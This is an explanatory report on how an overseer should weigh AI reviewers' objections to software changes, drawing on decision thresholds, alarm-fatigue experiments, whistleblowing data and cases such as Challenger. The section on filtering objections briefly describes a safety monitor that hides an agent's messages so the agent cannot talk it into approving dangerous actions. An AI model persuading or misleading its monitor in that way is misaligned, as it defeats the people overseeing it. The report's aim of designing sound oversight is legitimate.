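| Check while preparations continue | The check is worth more than it costs | Above 0.06% |
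| Delay the release for a day to check | The check is worth more than its cost plus the day's delay | Above 0.3% |
| Stop the release | The expected loss exceeds the cost of cancelling, and no remaining check is worth making | Above 5% |

At 0.76%, the company should be willing to wait two days for the result of the check but not three.

These thresholds change when the company can reverse its decision. If it can release the change to a few customers, watch the charges and undo everything within an hour, a fault might cost $50,000 instead of $1 million. The check would then be worth only about $300, less than its $500 cost, so it would be better to release the change and monitor it. Cancelling would never make sense, because it would cost as much as the fault.

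A deadline makes slow checks more expensive. If the full check would make the company miss a legal deadline and pay a $30,000 penalty, it would no longer be worth doing, but a one-hour test that finds 40% of faults would still be worth about $3,100. Running out of time isn't a reason to cancel, because it doesn't make the objection more likely to be right.

Larger losses lower every threshold. If a fault could permanently erase customer records at a cost of $20 million, the check would be worth about $122,000, and the threshold for stopping would fall from 5% to 0.25%. If no check were available, the objection alone would justify cancelling. After a clean check, however, the expected loss would be about $31,000, which is less than the cost of cancelling. A second independent check would reduce it to about $6,000.

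### Extreme claimed losses

The rule multiplies the probability by the loss, so a tiny probability of a huge loss can seem to justify almost any amount of checking. If an objector claims that a change could cause a $10 billion collapse of the payment network, even a probability of one in 100,000 gives an expected loss of $100,000, and the objector could always name a larger figure. Philosophers call a similar problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an enormous reward that is very unlikely to arrive.

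Weak checks are a bigger problem than good ones because the rule requires many more of them. With a possible loss of $1 billion and a starting probability of 0.76%, the company should make six independent $500 checks if each finds 80% of the remaining faults. After that, the probability would be too low to justify the cost of a seventh. But if each check found only 1%, the company would make about 500 of them under the rule, at a total cost of $250,000.

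One response is to cap the money and time spent on any single objection, including the overseer's attention. A cap is justified because the company has other objections to check and other risks to reduce. But a fixed cap could prevent it from investigating a real catastrophe. It is safer to set the cap before any objection arrives, based on how much damage each system could plausibly do, and to raise it if a check finds evidence for the objection.

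The other reply is to doubt the claimed loss. The 0.76% is the probability of an ordinary serious fault, which costs about $1 million, and the probability of a $10 billion collapse is far lower. If making the claimed loss ten times larger makes the claim more than ten times less likely to be true, the larger claim deserves less checking. Models may also exaggerate. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that language models systematically overestimated the severity of security flaws when they scored reports from the public, although the study didn't include the newest models.

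Scepticism can go too far, since some systems can cause enormous losses. The company should therefore judge the possible loss from what it knows about the system, such as whether the change can erase records or move money without a limit. If an objector claims a much larger loss, the overseer can ask for the exact steps that would lead to it and test the easiest one. A claim without those steps should get no more checking than an ordinary objection.

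## How overseers respond to dissent and to repeated false alarms

People seldom calculate whether an objection is worth checking, although an overseer can. In experiments, one dissenting adviser made people less willing to follow the others, whether the others were right or wrong. People who hear many false alarms often stop responding to alarms, including the correct ones.

### One dissenter on a panel

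In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, make predictions with AI advisers. Each person worked on one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. In each of 50 cases, participants answered, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five advisers, and answered again. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice, while each adviser was right 70% of the time.

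The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of tests, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. People may respond differently to language models that do their own reasoning.

Three advisers raised accuracy on the income task to 73.7%, compared with 70.6% for one adviser, and also helped on the dating task. They made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers did not do significantly better than one on any task.

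The next table shows how often participants switched to the answer of the majority of five advisers when their own first answer was different.

| Task | All five agreed | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissent clearly reduced switching on two tasks. On the income task, where people relied on the advisers most, the drop from 88% to 74% was not statistically significant.

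Participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks after a four-to-one split, but on none of them after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, and participants did lose confidence after three-to-two splits on two of the tasks. But the advice was also weaker. If the advisers had erred independently, a four-to-one majority would have been right about 93% of the time and a three-to-two majority only 70%, little better than the participants did alone.

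In panels of three advisers, a dissent weakened the majority's influence but did not help participants tell whether the majority was right. When the majority was wrong, participants who had started with the correct answer kept it 60% to 75% of the time if one adviser dissented, depending on the task, and 21% to 42% of the time if none did. When the majority was right, participants accepted its correction 31% to 46% of the time if one adviser dissented and 54% to 90% of the time if none did.

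The splits arose from the advisers' own predictions, so the unanimous cases were probably easier too. In a further test, 88 of the participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. This changed neither their accuracy nor how often they followed the panel.

### Dissenters who are wrong

Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments suggest why a dissent has this effect. One ally who answered correctly sharply reduced conformity, and in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported that a dissenter who answered incorrectly also reduced it. When the dissenter picked a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice, students made errors 9% of the time, compared with 37% in the main experiment, which had a unanimous majority. A dissenter who was wrong but closer to the correct length than the majority reduced the majority's influence by only about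 a third.

Much of the effect therefore comes from the break in unanimity. A mistaken objection can still help if it leads the overseer to examine a change that the other reviewers wrongly approved, but it can also make the overseer doubt four sound approvals. The comparison with Asch is loose, because his students could see the right answer for themselves and an overseer often can't.

Asch also tested what happens when a dissenter gives in. For six rounds a partner answered correctly, and 18 of 27 students resisted the majority completely. The partner then joined the majority, and the students gave in about as often as if they had never had support. When the partner left the room instead, students' errors rose less. An overseer who watches an objector back down during a discussion may likewise drop a doubt that nobody has answered, which is another reason to keep the objector's first verdict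 visible.

### Rare faults and false alarms

An overseer of payment software sees many objections, and most of them are wrong. One payment reviewer makes 61 objections per 1,000 changes, and only 12 of them, about one in five, are right. The table shows how this share depends on the base rate of faults, and compares the reviewer with a much better one that catches 95% of faults and objects to 1% of sound changes.

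| Share of changes with a fault | Objections that are right: payment reviewer | Objections that are right: much better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 96% |
| 2% | 20% | 66% |
| 0.2% | 2.3% | 16% |

If the company's programmers improve and faults become ten times rarer, even the better reviewer's objections will mostly be false. Automated warning systems have the same problem. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict.

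Lone objections are right even less often. If the five payment reviewers err independently, about one lone objection in 130 is correct. At that rate, an overseer who has handled 100 of them has a 46% chance of never having seen a correct one. They might well conclude that lone objections are worthless, even though each $500 check is worth about $6,100.

### The cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms from a system that has often been wrong. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% followed an all-or-none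 strategy.

Probability matching would be expensive for the payment company. Suppose an overseer knows that a fifth of a single reviewer's 61 objections are right, and investigates a fifth of them at random. With a check that finds 80% of faults, this costs about $6,000 and finds about two faults. Investigating all 61 would cost about $30,000 and find nearly ten faults, each of which could cost the company $1 million.

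Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked more closely at how individuals respond to alarms. In their first experiment, 56 students monitored containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers but also went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty. The students had no way to check an alarm.

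In the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all of them when 70% or more were true. Individual students behaved very differently, although the averages resembled probability matching. Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost every alarm.

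Ignoring the alarms was sensible under the rules of this experiment. Students lost two points whether they missed a fault or reworked a good container, so when most alarms were false, ignoring them all gave the best expected score on that task. It also left more time for the arithmetic. But for the payment overseer, one mistake does far more harm than the other, so ignoring every alarm could be ruinous.

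The evidence on how many false alarms people tolerate is mixed. Manzey and colleagues report that in an experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded quickly when only 39% of warnings were true, but slowed down when 25% were. Drivers may tolerate far fewer false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people dashcam videos and played beeps to warn them of hazards. When every beep was true, people located hazards faster, even though a fifth of the hazards had no beep. In a second experiment that included false beeps, the beeps no longer helped people detect hazards, whether 80% or 50% of them were true.

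Song and Wolfe also cite driving studies in which people followed warnings about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. Those studies had eight or fewer false alarms per session, while Song and Wolfe's had at least 20, so people may respond to the number of false alarms as well as the rate. The hazards in their second experiment were also easy to see, and participants were right about 93% of the time, which left little room for a warning to help.

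### Over-trusting silence

False alarms can make people ignore warnings, but an overseer can also wrongly assume that all is well because nobody objected. In the chemical plant experiment, how students responded to alarms was largely separate from how much they trusted silence. Every student relied on silence as long as it was right at least 86% of the time, however many false alarms there had been. Some stopped relying on it, but only when the system missed more faults. Manzey and colleagues note, however, that false alarms reduced trust in both alarms and silence in some other studies.

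An overseer of payment changes would learn to trust unanimous approval, because it is right more than 99% of the time. But it is right that often mostly because faults are rare, so a good record of approvals is weak evidence that the advisers would catch the next fault.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had students search mammograms for cancers. Each student saw 1,000 images under each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. Software marked the right spot on 60 of these 100, the wrong spot on 20 and nothing on the other 20. Students missed far more cancers when the software had marked the wrong spot or nothing.

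One remedy was to show the marks only after students had searched the image and given a first answer. This reduced misses from 29% to 21% without increasing false alarms. The gain came from images with a mark in the wrong place. The delay made no clear difference when the software marked nothing, and when the software marked the right spot, misses rose from 6% to 11%. An overseer who reads a change before seeing the verdicts might therefore be harder to mislead with a wrong objection, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that reading first helps when an adviser fails to object to a real problem.

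In another of Kunar's experiments, students missed more cancers when they had to ask for the software's marks than when the marks appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), though they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). They asked for the marks on only 34% of images. If a company shows the advisers' objections only when overseers click a button, many overseers may never click it.

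### What override rates show

Doctors often override alerts. In the mammography trial with 54,991 women, radiologists overrode about 95% of the flags that only the software had raised. Most of those flags were false, so the radiologists had not necessarily stopped paying attention. Nobody can tell good judgment from fatigue using an override rate without also knowing how many of the dismissed alerts were correct.

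The same problem affects approval rates in software work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't agree to everything. But a careful user would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were harmless, and people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

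### Approval fatigue in coding

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers overall caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

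An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so asking them to review everything the check had allowed would have added very little protection.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team users. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but asks for more independent confirmation of a different claim, that auto mode stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

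The decline during a session may have happened because testers grew tired, or because they learned from dozens of harmless requests that the next one would probably be harmless too. A break would help with tiredness but would not undo what they had learned.

These figures probably overstate how often an overseer would dismiss a correct objection. A permission request appears before ordinary commands and doesn't signal a problem, while an objection warns about one particular change. The study is a better guide to what happens if a company makes a person sign off on every change, including those all the advisers approve.

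### Filtering objections first

If people tire of false alarms, a second automated check could remove some before anyone sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first check that wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reconsidered only the blocked actions and reduced the rate to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of only 52 real cases, too small for a precise estimate.

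If the payment company had the same rates, the second check would spare the overseer about 79 false alarms per 1,000 changes, saving roughly $40,000 in investigations. It would also let through about two more faults, costing $2 million. An overseer who investigates every warning properly should therefore do without the second check. But if false alarms would otherwise lead the overseer to dismiss more than about 11% of correct warnings, the system catches more faults with the second check, provided that the overseer takes all the remaining warnings seriously. The company needs to measure how often the overseer dismisses correct warnings before it can decide how strict the second check should be.

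The second check should also judge the action, not the agent's account of it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the checking model reads so the agent can't persuade that model to approve something dangerous. The check performed worse when the model also read those messages and the results of the agent's commands.

### An alert budget, ranked by risk

An *alert budget* limits how many warnings a person receives. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (Yuan, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) tested one in a simulation. The software predicted whether any of nine symptoms would get much worse in the 30 days after a cancer treatment. The cancer doctors on the team chose an alert rate of 10% as a compromise between missing high-risk patients and causing alarm fatigue. For nausea, 28.5% of alerts were right, compared with a base rate of 9.2%, and the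 alerts caught 34.5% of the cases where it got much worse.

Each symptom had its own 10% alert budget, so at least one alert came before 35.7% of treatments. An overseer who allows each of five advisers a few objections a week could similarly receive more objections in total than expected.

Yuan and colleagues then limited total alerts to 10% of treatments in two ways. Giving each symptom an equal share made a larger share of alerts correct but caught fewer cases. Applying one risk threshold to every symptom made alerts more precise for seven of the nine, but the system gave no alerts for anxiety or nausea, the two symptoms that got worse least often. They did not test any of these limits with working doctors, so the simulation measures the trade-off between precision and missed cases but not whether fewer alerts make doctors pay more attention.

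A company that ranked objections by probability alone could silence warnings about rare disasters in the same way. A 5% chance of a $50,000 fault means an expected loss of $2,500, while a 0.5% chance of a $2 million fault means an expected loss of $10,000. The second objection should rank higher, although it is only a tenth as likely to be right.

Ranking objections by how alarming they are can help an overseer with a small budget for checks find more of the correct ones. In the earlier example of a log with 200 lone objections, the 40 most alarming included six of the estimated ten that were right. An overseer with time for only 40 checks would therefore investigate 60% of the correct objections by starting with the most alarming, but only 20% on average by choosing at random. The other 160 would still include about four correct objections. If each of those four concerned a $1 million fault,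 all 160 would be worth checking, at a total cost of only $80,000. The budget should limit how many objections interrupt the overseer, while engineers or automated tests check the rest.

### Grouping repeated objections

Many false alarms may have a single cause. The reviewer that wrongly objected to 49 sound changes is an example, since 40 of them used the same library. If the reviewer catches 60% of faults whether or not a change uses the library, it makes about 61 objections per 1,000 changes, 41 of them involving the library. Combining those 41 into one entry would leave the overseer with about 21 items to read instead of 61, and more than half of the other 20 objections would be right.

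None of the experiments described here tested grouping, so the argument for it depends on this arithmetic and on the signs that people respond to the number of false alarms. Claude Code has a related rule, under which the system returns control to the user only after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Before then, the agent usually responds to a block by looking for a safer way to continue.

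Grouping can also hide a correct objection. Roughly one of the 41 objections about the library would be right, and an overseer who dismissed the whole group would miss it. Someone should check a few randomly chosen objections from each group, and the software should list an objection separately if it is about a new line of code or a new way the change could fail.

### Reasons that people can check

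The remedy with the strongest evidence is letting people verify alarms. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check an alarm against reliable data before deciding what to do. Each check took about eight seconds away from an arithmetic task the students were also doing. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. In a third experiment, checks took about 14 seconds, and the result was much the same. In a fourth, the result depended on how much other work people had.

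Checking alarms left students less time for arithmetic. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. An adviser that objects to a busy overseer should therefore include the quickest test that could settle the objection, such as a link to the line of code and a program that reproduces the double charge.

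Explanations help much less when people can't check them. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, every adviser gave reasons, but when the panel was unanimously wrong on the income task, participants still gave up correct answers about 80% of the time.

Overseers may also need to learn how their past decisions turned out. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products with help from an alarm system that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Students relied too little on the good system, and telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of it and improved their results. But students also relied on the poor system, and feedback didn't stop them. An overseer who gets regular reports from the objection log might therefore learn to use good advisers more, but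 the company should remove bad ones itself.

### Planted test cases

A company can test its overseer's attention by planting cases whose answers it knows, as the coding study did with dangerous commands. Kunar cites a similar test in a clinic, where researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into the normal workload, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

Planted cases might also improve attention, because people find things more often when they expect to find them. In a laboratory study that Kunar describes, people missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 7% when they appeared in half. If the payment company added ten correct objections to the roughly 200 lone objections that arise per 1,000 changes, the share that is right would rise from 0.76% to about 5%, and the extra checks would cost $5,000. Neither of the two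 planted tests measured whether people became more careful afterwards, so the company should verify any improvement.

Ten cases give only a rough measure of how often the overseer investigates. If the overseer investigates eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 49% to 94%. With more than ten cases, spreading them over the working day would also show whether attention falls after many false alarms.

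To test whether the overseer relies too much on the absence of objections, the company needs to mix faulty changes that all the advisers have approved into the unanimously approved changes that the overseer inspects. Planted objections don't test this. The company should leave every planted case out of the objection log and make sure that no planted fault can go live. The coding study changed only the text of the request, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

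## What organisations have learned from dissenters and whistleblowers

Some organisations publish how often people were right to object to decisions their colleagues had approved. In the official figures, investigators confirmed between about one in five and three in five of the cases they finished. The payment company can't use those rates to decide how much weight to give an AI reviewer's objection, partly because a person who objects may lose their career and a model faces no such risk. The procedures that organisations built for handling dissent are easier to apply to AI reviewers.

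### What it costs to object

Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) points out that reporting a colleague or a superior remains risky whatever the formal protections. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees who report wrongdoing, gives an example in its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*. A chief financial officer complained to an agency's leaders, its inspector general and Congress, and alleged that the agency retaliated by suspending the officer's security clearance and then ending the officer's employment. The case was settled, and the settlement included $600,000.

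Economists call an action like this a *costly signal*, because people who don't mean it would rarely accept the consequences. Suppose an engineer thinks an objection has a probability *q* of being right, values preventing the fault at *B*, and expects to lose *K* by objecting. The engineer will object only if *q* × *B* is greater than *K*, so *q* has to exceed *K* / *B*. If *K* is half of *B*, only engineers who think they are probably right will object.

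The table shows what this does to 1,000 private doubts, assuming that the engineers judge their own chances correctly.

| How sure the engineer is | Doubts | Correct doubts | Spoken if objecting is free | Spoken if *K* / *B* is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 900 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 80 | 0 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 20 | 20 |

When objecting carries a personal risk, 70% of objections are right, compared with 4.8% when it carries none. But the risk also silences 34 of the 48 correct doubts, so an organisation that punishes dissent gets credible objections but misses most of the faults its staff have noticed. The risk can also deter people with more to lose instead of people with weaker evidence. An engineer about to retire, for example, may speak up on weaker evidence than a new one would.

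An AI reviewer is like an engineer who loses nothing by objecting. The company can still separate the reviewer's strong doubts from its weak ones by asking it for a probability, if its probabilities are informative, and can keep the weak doubts on record.

### How often reports prove right

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025 through hotlines, websites and other channels. NAVEX sells software for managing such reports. The median organisation had a substantiation rate of 44%, but the middle 80% of organisations ranged from 8% to 83%.

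"Substantiated" here means that an investigation found the report correct or partly correct. The calculation leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information, which raises the rate. If investigators could not decide on 20 of every 100 reports, a 44% rate would mean they had substantiated about 35 of the 100.

Across all the organisations, investigators substantiated 83% of reports about imminent threats and 74% of those about misuse of company assets, but only 32% of those about discrimination and 16% of those about retaliation. Missing equipment is probably easier to prove than a manager's motive, so a low rate doesn't show that the people reporting were wrong.

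Named reports did better than anonymous ones, with median rates of 50% and 34%. This may be because people who take a personal risk are surer of their facts, or because named reports are easier to check. Investigators can question a named reporter, but in the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up.

In official whistleblowing schemes, much depends on which disclosures are chosen for investigation. The US Office of Special Counsel received 2,535 disclosures in fiscal year 2025 and referred 23 to agency heads for investigation. In the last six months of 2025, Australian agencies made 497 decisions on whether to pass a disclosure on for investigation and passed on 106, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Biannual Report July – December 2025* (2026).

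| Scheme | Share passed on for investigation | Finished investigations that found wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal year 2025 | 0.9% | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| Australia, July to December 2025 | 21% | 11 of 51 (22%) |

The scheme with the stricter filter has the higher success rate, as in the mammography trial, where radiologists followed up very few of the cases that only the software flagged. But the two schemes cover different kinds of complaint, so the filter may explain only part of the gap. Many of the finished investigations began in earlier periods, so dividing 30 by 2,535 would not give the share of disclosures that are right. In both countries, the agency a complaint is about usually investigates itself, which may make the rates too low.

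Investigations can be useful even when they find no wrongdoing. In Australia, 27 of the 51 investigations led to recommendations, although only 11 found misconduct that the law covers. Investigations also take a lot of work. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) reports that investigations often involve interviewing 15 or more witnesses, and that there was one founded case of wrongdoing for the year.

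The company shouldn't use any of these rates as a prior for its objection log. Employees choose what to report, whereas an AI reviewer has to give a verdict on every change. An employee's claim also reaches an investigator without four colleagues first examining the same evidence and rejecting it.

### Do more reports mean more trouble?

*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) examines more than 2 million internal reports from over 1,000 publicly traded American companies. It finds that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, smaller settlements and fewer fines. Some executives aim for zero internal reports, which the paper argues is a mistake.

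The effects are modest. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the research, which covered over 900 companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of a reporting system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the next year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%.

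This is a correlation, and the companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, while those that used them least tended to have weaker governance. A well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, without the first causing the second. NAVEX, which supplied the data, also sells reporting systems. The result is still good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company. If it were such a sign, companies with more reports should also face more lawsuits.

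The payment company therefore shouldn't judge a panel by how rarely it objects. A quiet panel may have little to object to, or its members may be withholding their doubts, as models often do in discussions.

Welch and Stubben also found that second-hand reports were more credible on average than first-hand ones, because first-hand reports were more often about minor personal grievances. Reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers explained that some employees hold back details until they find somebody they trust. A model that returns only "reject" may also have more information to give, although it isn't holding it back for lack of trust.

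### Consistent minorities

In a 1969 experiment on how dissenters influence a majority, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were actors. When both actors called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.4% of their answers. When the actors said "green" for only two thirds of the slides, the figure fell to 1.25%. People in groups without actors almost never said "green". Moscovici concluded that a minority gains influence by being consistent.

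The effect is much smaller than that of the unanimous majorities in Asch's experiments, and it took two dissenters to produce. In a later experiment by Moscovici and Lage, a single consistent dissenter had almost no influence.

Moscovici also proposed that minorities change what people think, while majorities mostly change what people say. In 1980 he and Bernard Personnaz reported that a dissenter who called blue slides green shifted the colour of the afterimage that people saw on a white screen. That result has not held up well. In one replication majorities produced the shift too, and Robin Martin failed to reproduce the original pattern in a series of attempts published in 1998. The broader idea has more support. Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 studies in 1994 and found that minorities had most effect on opinions that people gave in private and on questions only indirectly related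 to the one in dispute.

People are impressed by a dissenter who stays consistent because holding out alone is unpleasant, so persistence suggests conviction. Overseers can't assume that a model is under the same pressure, so one who reacts to a model that keeps objecting as they would to a stubborn colleague will give its objection too much weight.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against the group. Organisations like the idea because it provides dissent without anyone risking a career. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One argued a position the group knew she held, one argued a position the group knew she rejected, and one kept her own view hidden. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of them. This is surprising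 for the first kind, who also believed what she argued and differed from the sincere dissenter only in being assigned to argue it.

In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied the tendency of groups to look for information that supports their first choice. Real disagreement among the members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

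Devil's advocates may still be useful. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. Nemeth's experiments measured ideas and arguments, which may not lead to better decisions.

The tests by Li and colleagues, in which groups of language models chose better with one assigned adversary, also give the role some support.

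However, the overseer should not count an assigned adversary's vote. An adviser told to object will do so whether or not there is a fault, so its catch rate and false-objection rate are both 100% and the likelihood ratio is 1. Only its reasons can provide evidence. The log should mark assigned objections, because otherwise they will make other lone objections look less reliable than they are.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

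In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The majority judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) dissented in the estimate itself, writing that the activities detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort.

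Much of the dispute concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The majority thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. INR accepted the view of the Energy Department's centrifuge experts that the tubes were poorly suited to this, and thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. The Energy Department agreed with INR about the tubes but with the majority about the programme as a whole. Counting each agency equally would have given the centrifuge experts' view no extra weight, even though the question was about centrifuges.

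The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart the programme. INR was right on the main point, although it had also believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear-related capabilities. In the same document as its nuclear dissent, INR joined the other agencies in wrongly judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

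The dissent reached the officials who read the classified estimate closely. The public version, released the same month, mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but didn't name the agencies and left out INR's broader objection.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. According to the report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, NASA managers challenged the reasoning and Thiokol's managers asked to confer privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, kept objecting. A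 senior manager then told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the managers decided without the engineers.

Thiokol told NASA that it now supported the launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anybody on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. The officials who made the final decision never learned that the engineers had objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

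Thiokol's engineers had agreed among themselves before the managers overruled them, so this was not a lone objection. The case shows what can happen when a decision-maker sees only final verdicts.

The engineers also made a weaker case than they could have. One of the flights with damaged seals was in warm weather, which made temperature look unimportant. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Both sides had this information that evening, and someone who had asked what data would settle the dispute could have made the comparison in minutes.

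### Why famous dissenters give no base rate

Stories like these come from a sample of disasters, so they are poor evidence that lone dissenters are usually right. After a disaster, investigators look for people who warned of it, and they often find some. At best, that shows the catch rate, or how often somebody objects when there is a fault. To learn how often objections are right, one needs a sample of objections, including those forgotten because nothing went wrong.

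The payment company would create the same illusion if it released every change that drew a lone objection. Only one or two in every 200 of those changes would be faulty, but staff would talk about those faults and the reviewer that had predicted them. Every dissenter they talked about would have been right, although fewer than 1% of lone objections are.

If NASA had delayed Challenger's launch until a warmer day, the engineers would have been right, but nobody could have proved it. Famous cases therefore leave out correct objections that managers acted on, as well as mistaken ones that they ignored, and nobody knows how many there are of either kind.

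### A standing procedure for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal process for staff who disagree with it. It expects employees to discuss disagreements with their supervisors first. If that fails, they can file a non-concurrence against a draft document, or a *differing professional opinion* against a position the agency has already adopted. *NRC’s Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case of the second kind. After a backup generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant, the NRC let the owner run the reactor with only one backup generator for longer than its licence allowed, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval.

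The process then runs as follows:

1. The employee submits the opinion in writing.
2. A manager appoints a panel, typically of three people, to review it.
3. The panel reports its findings to a senior manager, who decides.
4. The employee can appeal to a higher level, which gives a final decision and its reasons.

NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), a case file the agency released that year, shows how the process worked in practice. In a nine-page opinion dated 6 October 2008, an employee objected to the way the staff was closing a long-running safety issue. Four weeks later Leeds (2008), the head of the office that regulates reactors, appointed three colleagues to examine the objection in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*. The 2004 rules set a limit of 120 days without an approved extension, but by the summer of 2009 the case was under appeal. The panel answered to a manager with a stake in the outcome, and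 only the appeal took the decision out of his hands.

Little has been published about outcomes. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions, and NRC (2014) reports a survey of the 12 people who had filed differing opinions and still worked there. Nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight called the panel knowledgeable and impartial, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey missed everybody who had left, possibly including the least satisfied, and satisfaction doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

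The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two cases in which panels upheld a dissenter at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In one, the NRC had dismissed safety concerns. In the other, it had cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for violations without justification, and the dissenter thought it had been too strict. The organisation is a critic of the NRC and chose which cases to describe, so they don't show how often dissenters are right.

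Slow handling of disputes has been a persistent problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a rapid route and new time goals (NRC, 2023), and Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, recommended handling disputes faster and scaling the effort to how much each one matters for safety. The agency changed the process again in March 2026 to shorten each case, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

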